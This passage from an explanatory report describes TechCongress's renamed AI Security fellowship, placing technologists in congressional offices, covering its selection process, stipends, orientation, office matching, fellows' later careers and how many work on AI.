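The change can be dated only roughly. Copies of the older version survive from 12 December 2024 and 21 September 2025. The September copy is weak evidence that TechCongress was still using the old name then, because the page may have been outdated or TechCongress may have adopted the new name elsewhere first. Copies of Chaudhary's and Kwegyir-Aggrey's biographies from 15 January 2026 both call the person an AI Security Fellow, so the new name was in use by then. TechCongress most likely made the change in the last months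 of 2025 or the first two weeks of 2026. By then the fellows who had started in November 2024 had finished, or nearly finished, their first year.

### Possible reasons for the new name

TechCongress does not explain the new name on its programme page or in the fellows' biographies, and has made no known public statement about it. The most likely reason is that "AI safety" had become an awkward phrase in Washington.

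The revocation of Biden's order was an early sign. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The US made a similar change in June, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI, according to NIST's website. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a study of a hacking contest held that March and April, refers to the two bodies as the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute.

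TechCongress had practical reasons to follow. It needs the goodwill of both parties to place fellows in Congress, and most of its AI fellows worked for an office that no longer had "safety" in its name. The fellowship's new name matches the British wording, however, since the American government dropped "safety" without replacing it with "security". The changes evidently caused some confusion, as TechCongress's biography of Kwegyir-Aggrey calls his host the "Center for AI Safety and Innovation", a mixture of the old name and the new one.

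TechCongress may also have thought that "security" described the fellows' work better. Edelman leads a security team, and Liang tests models for national security risks. The word is a poorer fit for Kwegyir-Aggrey's work in statistics and Moix's work on social programmes, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The new names do not show how far the work changed. The institute had already planned under Biden to put national security first in its testing, so BABL AI's *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), a company blog post updated in February 2026, overstates the shift when it describes a move from reducing risks towards competitiveness, standards and national security. Paul Christiano, a senior technical adviser at CAISI, had evaluated frontier models both there and at its predecessor, according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement that he was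 joining its board. In July 2026 CyberScoop's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* described CAISI as a key federal hub for assessing the threats and harms of AI systems.

The institute also gained a new mandate to replace part of the old one. According to a CAISI post on its research questions, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives NIST the job of leading "the development of the science of measuring and evaluating AI models". Kwegyir-Aggrey's statistical work fits that description closely, but it would also have fitted the fellowship as TechCongress advertised it in 2024. Chaudhary's role is the one most clearly described in the new administration's terms, but TechCongress published no account of her work before January 2025 that would show whether the job itself had changed.

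## How TechCongress trains technologists for Congress and matches them with offices

TechCongress sends AI specialists to Congress through its Congressional Innovation Fellowship, which accepts many kinds of technologists and has no separate AI track. Fellows who work on AI do so because their host office wants help with it, and most also cover other subjects.

The 2025 class had no focus areas, but for the 2026 class TechCongress invited applications from experts in digital service delivery, climate technology, criminal justice and space. For 2027 it chose three focus areas: climate and energy, government innovation, and the way science is funded and carried out. It wanted only one or two fellows from these fields in each class. Khan, in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, explains that technology policy had spread into areas such as housing and health care, so TechCongress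 had to widen its idea of a technologist. It probably didn't need to add AI as a focus area, because data scientists and machine-learning engineers were already applying.

### Eligibility and pay

The terms for the class starting in January 2027 depend on experience.

| | Early-career track | Senior track |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Two to six years | Eight years or more |
| Term | January to October 2027, with an optional two weeks more | January to December 2027, with an optional month more |
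| Stipend | $6,500 a month, equivalent to $78,000 a year | $100,600 a year |

TechCongress counts experience from the end of an undergraduate degree. Graduate study and full-time military service count, but internships do not, so someone can apply straight after a doctorate but not straight after a bachelor's degree. Applicants with seven years' experience select both tracks on the form. TechCongress then decides case by case which one they will join and sets a stipend between those of the two tracks.

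The Senior figure comes from a job notice that TechCongress (2026) published in May. It is higher than the $96,750 TechCongress set for Senior Fellows in 2026. Fellows can also claim up to $2,000 each for relocation, a first month's housing and official travel, plus $425 a month towards health insurance and $500 for work clothes.

Applicants must be US citizens or eligible for the Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals programme, and they must move to Washington. They do not need a technical degree, but they must understand how technology works and be able to explain it. They also do not need to have worked in government, according to *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. Past fellows have included journalists, geneticists and economists, according to Khan.

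### Choosing the fellows

Applicants write an essay on their qualifications, another on their motivations, and a technology policy memo. The memo tests a skill that fellows will use, since congressional staff write such memos to explain an issue to a member and recommend what to do. Applicants also submit the names of two referees and a résumé of up to two pages. They must remove their own names from the résumé, including from the file name and any list of publications.

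TechCongress' *Selection Timeline* describes the remaining steps. A technical panel scores the anonymous applications on motivation, qualifications and the ability to explain technical ideas. TechCongress staff then choose candidates for a 20-minute interview, which covers their motivations and how well they explain technology. Those who do well have a second, 45-minute interview over Zoom. Staff check references before making offers. In 2023, typically 35 to 40 of the hundreds of applicants reached the first interview, according to TechCongress' *The Selections Process for our June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellowship*.

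In 2023 TechCongress also judged applicants on how likely they were to stay in Congress after the fellowship. Its current criteria don't include this, but TechCongress still tells applicants that staying on is "exactly what we're trying to accomplish".

Applicants may use AI to write their essays. Khan thinks a ban would not stop them, but says reviewers notice when a language model has answered the personal questions. TechCongress usually allows eight to ten weeks for selection, but it allowed much longer for the 2027 class. Applications closed on 25 June 2026, and it aimed to finalize the class by mid-November.

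### Three weeks of orientation

Khan calls the fellowship "a master's in Congress". Fellows on both tracks begin with the same three-week orientation. One part covers how Congress makes policy. In the other, fellows visit universities, civil society groups and technology companies to hear different views on common disputes in technology policy.

In the first week of the January 2026 orientation, according to TechCongress, fellows mapped the organisations that deal with Congress and learned how a bill becomes law. They also studied committee jurisdictions, the rules for which committee handles which subject. These rules matter to anyone working on AI because no single committee controls it. Fellows in the 2025 class, for example, worked on AI for House committees on the judiciary, appropriations and competition with China.

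In the second week, fellows studied sample memos, learned about the letters that members send, and planned a committee hearing. They also learned how a member's personal office differs from a committee in its habits and hierarchy. Two former fellows presented case studies from their time in Congress. B Cavello had worked on algorithmic accountability, meaning companies' responsibility for the effects of their automated systems, for Senator Ron Wyden. Lacey Strahm had worked on national data privacy for the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The class also visited the Congressional Research Service, which provides research to members and their staff.

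Towards the end of the third week, fellows learned how to research possible hosts. On 29 January they met congressional staff at a launch event on Capitol Hill, including staff from offices working on export controls, national security and the resilience of the electricity grid. Fellows from Horizon, the institute at the centre of the 2023 dispute over outside funding, also attended and joined a tour of Capitol Hill.

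Fellows still have some things to learn on the job after three weeks of classes. Julie Lin, a former Microsoft hardware engineer and 2022 fellow, told TechCongress in an interview that new arrivals in a congressional office "just get thrown in". She said Microsoft had a document for most procedures, but people in Congress passed on much of what they knew by word of mouth.

### Finding an office

Fellows join the programme without knowing where they will work. TechCongress sets aside the next three weeks for them to find an office, and the fellow and the office must both agree to the match.

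TechCongress first emails House and Senate offices the fellows' names, biographies and contact details. Interested offices can write to a fellow directly or ask TechCongress for an introduction. Fellows also approach offices themselves, and TechCongress uses its network to help them get meetings. According to TechCongress's *How to host a fellow*, each office then follows its own hiring process. It can interview as many fellows as it likes but can make only one offer at a time, since it can host only one person. It does not need TechCongress's approval for the offer, and the fellow can decline.

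This gives fellows much more choice than the AI fellows had in 2024, when TechCongress assigned each one to a department. It also takes time; in 2026 the interviews ran through February and March, well beyond the planned three weeks.

TechCongress encourages each fellow to find out whether an office's politics, legislative priorities and way of working suit them. It also tries to send equal numbers of fellows to Democrats and Republicans. The 2025 class split evenly, with seven fellows for each party. In 2026, eight fellows went to Democratic offices or committee staffs, six went to Republican ones, and one went to the House Appropriations Committee, though TechCongress does not say which party's staff she joined. TechCongress had hoped to recruit up to 20 fellows that year, ten for each party.

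Some committees may be reluctant to take fellows because their staff need security clearances. The fellowship does not require a clearance, and a fellow without one cannot read classified documents or attend classified briefings. Getting one could also take up much of a ten- or twelve-month term. Fellows can still work on AI and national security in other offices. Nate Owens, a former Army counterintelligence specialist in the 2026 class, covers the subject in the personal office of Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri.

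TechCongress says that no fellow has ever failed to find a placement, but this may be out of date. The claim appears in *Application & Fellowship Resources* next to a total of 95 fellows, which TechCongress passed some time ago. TechCongress announced placements for 15 of the 16 fellows who arrived in January 2026. Its list of the class, *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, gives no office for the sixteenth, Chris Pisani, who may have left the programme for a reason other than failing to find a placement.

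Host offices pay nothing, and ethics rules prevent them from adding to a fellow's stipend. Because fellows are not supposed to replace paid staff, TechCongress has a policy against placing fellows in the same office two years in a row. It evidently makes exceptions, since Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota had a fellow in both 2025 and 2026, as did the majority staffs of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House select committee on China, and the minority staff of the House Judiciary Committee.

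Once the fellow starts work, the office directs them. The fellow reports to a senior staff member, such as the legislative director, and the two agree on a portfolio. TechCongress encourages offices to limit the portfolio to technology but doesn't require it. For example, Stephen Duraiswamy's portfolio with Representative Matt Van Epps of Tennessee includes trade and education as well as cybersecurity and space.

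### From fellow to staff member

Connor Sandagata's fellowship year led to a permanent job. He studied international relations at the University of Rochester, specialising in mathematical modelling, and became a senior data scientist at WPA Intelligence, where he used machine learning to analyse public opinion for political campaigns and built models that helped them decide which voters to target. *Connor Sandagata*, a TechCongress profile, describes him as interested in metascience, the study of how research is done and funded, and in making government work better.

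After orientation in January 2025, Sandagata joined Rounds's office to work on AI and science policy. The office was a good match for a data scientist interested in metascience, and it already had experience with AI policy from the Senate's AI Insight Forums in 2023. TechCongress has not said which other offices he considered or why Rounds's office chose him.

At the end of the year, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming hired Sandagata as a policy advisor. According to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers*, his portfolio covers AI, technology, innovation, export controls and permits for data centres. Lummis's office had hosted another member of the same class, Matt Burtell, who worked on AI and competition policy. The office's experience with him may have helped Sandagata, though there is no source for this. Rounds took a new fellow in 2026, Kent Keil, whose portfolio also includes AI.

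Candace Moix became a Senior Fellow in January 2024. She had studied terrorism and security, then took a master's degree in computer science on a government scholarship and worked as an intelligence analyst. When she joined the fellowship, she wrote that analysts can feel far removed from decisions and that she wanted to improve people's safety more directly. She also hoped to learn about medical technology. She spent the fellowship with Senator Peter Welch, then became an AI fellow at the Department of Health and Human Services.

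Sandagata and four other members of the 14-person 2025 class took staff jobs in Congress. The other four stayed with the office or committee that had hosted them. These hosts could try out the fellows for a long period before hiring them, while someone else paid for the fellowship.

TechCongress's running totals need dates because old ones remain on its website. In June 2025 it reported that 123 fellows had been placed and 30 had been hired as staff. By the end of that year the figures were 130 and 35. Both sets of figures mean that roughly a quarter of fellows had gone on to staff jobs. The rise to 130 is odd, since no new class started in between. In June 2026 Khan put the number placed at nearly 140, which fits the earlier figure of 123 plus the 15 placed in 2026. The 35 hired as staff probably includes people who have since left Congress, so it does not measure how many technologists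 the programme has added to the current staff.

### How many fellows work on AI

Eight of the 14 portfolios that TechCongress announced for its 2025 class mention AI, as do nine of the 15 for 2026. The share was slightly lower, at half, among the fellows of 2023 and January 2024. Of the 17 fellows with AI in their portfolios in 2025 and 2026, nine worked for Republicans and eight for Democrats.

The fellows' work varies widely. Joe Putnik worked on AI and free speech for the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff. Jeremy Yu works for Representative Julie Fedorchak of North Dakota on AI and energy, including power lines and data centres. Evan Straka covers AI and the future of work for Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, and also helps develop AI tools for the office's staff. This last task is unusual, because TechCongress tells applicants they will advise on policy rather than build products.

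These counts are only a rough guide to how much AI work the fellows do. They include Dhruv Kathuria, who covered AI in health care as one of five subjects, and leave out two fellows working on export controls, which can cover the chips used to train AI models. House staff who work on AI normally cover other subjects too. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found that no representative appeared to employ anyone to work only on AI. Moran, a Republican, was recruiting a fellow directly to do so in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

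The counts are even weaker evidence of influence. They show that offices were willing to give AI work to people from outside Congress, but not whether members took their advice. An office that chose an AI specialist may already have been planning to work on AI.

A count of the laws that fellows helped to pass would miss some of their effect. TechCongress tells applicants that passing a bill during a fellowship is rare, and that it judges success more by what fellows learn. Crystal Grant, a geneticist who worked for Senator Elizabeth Warren in 2020, helped with three bills, none of which was introduced. But she wrote for TechCongress that her research into statistical methods at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention led the agency to correct its figures on the risk of death from COVID-19 for people of colour.

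### A fellowship that recruits for AI

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has a track for AI fellows in Congress. The track, now called the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI, began as the Rapid Response Cohort in AI, whose corporate funding drew criticism in 2023. Scientists could apply directly to the track for the 2026–27 year, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). AAAS sought people from a range of disciplines and career stages, including some from industry.

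The association chose six AI fellows from more than 230 candidates for 2025–26. One was Guenevere Chen, an associate professor of electrical engineering who works on protecting AI systems from cyberattacks. According to Wood (2025), she had a two-week orientation and then competitive interviews before joining the office of Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota.

The AAAS and TechCongress programmes differ more in how they recruit fellows than in what happens after recruitment. Klobuchar's office also hosted a TechCongress fellow in 2025, Lauren Luo, a former Instagram engineer who worked on AI, privacy, antitrust and consumer protection. Unlike the AAAS, TechCongress cannot be sure of sending a set number of AI specialists to Congress each year, but its fellows can move to other subjects if offices need them more.
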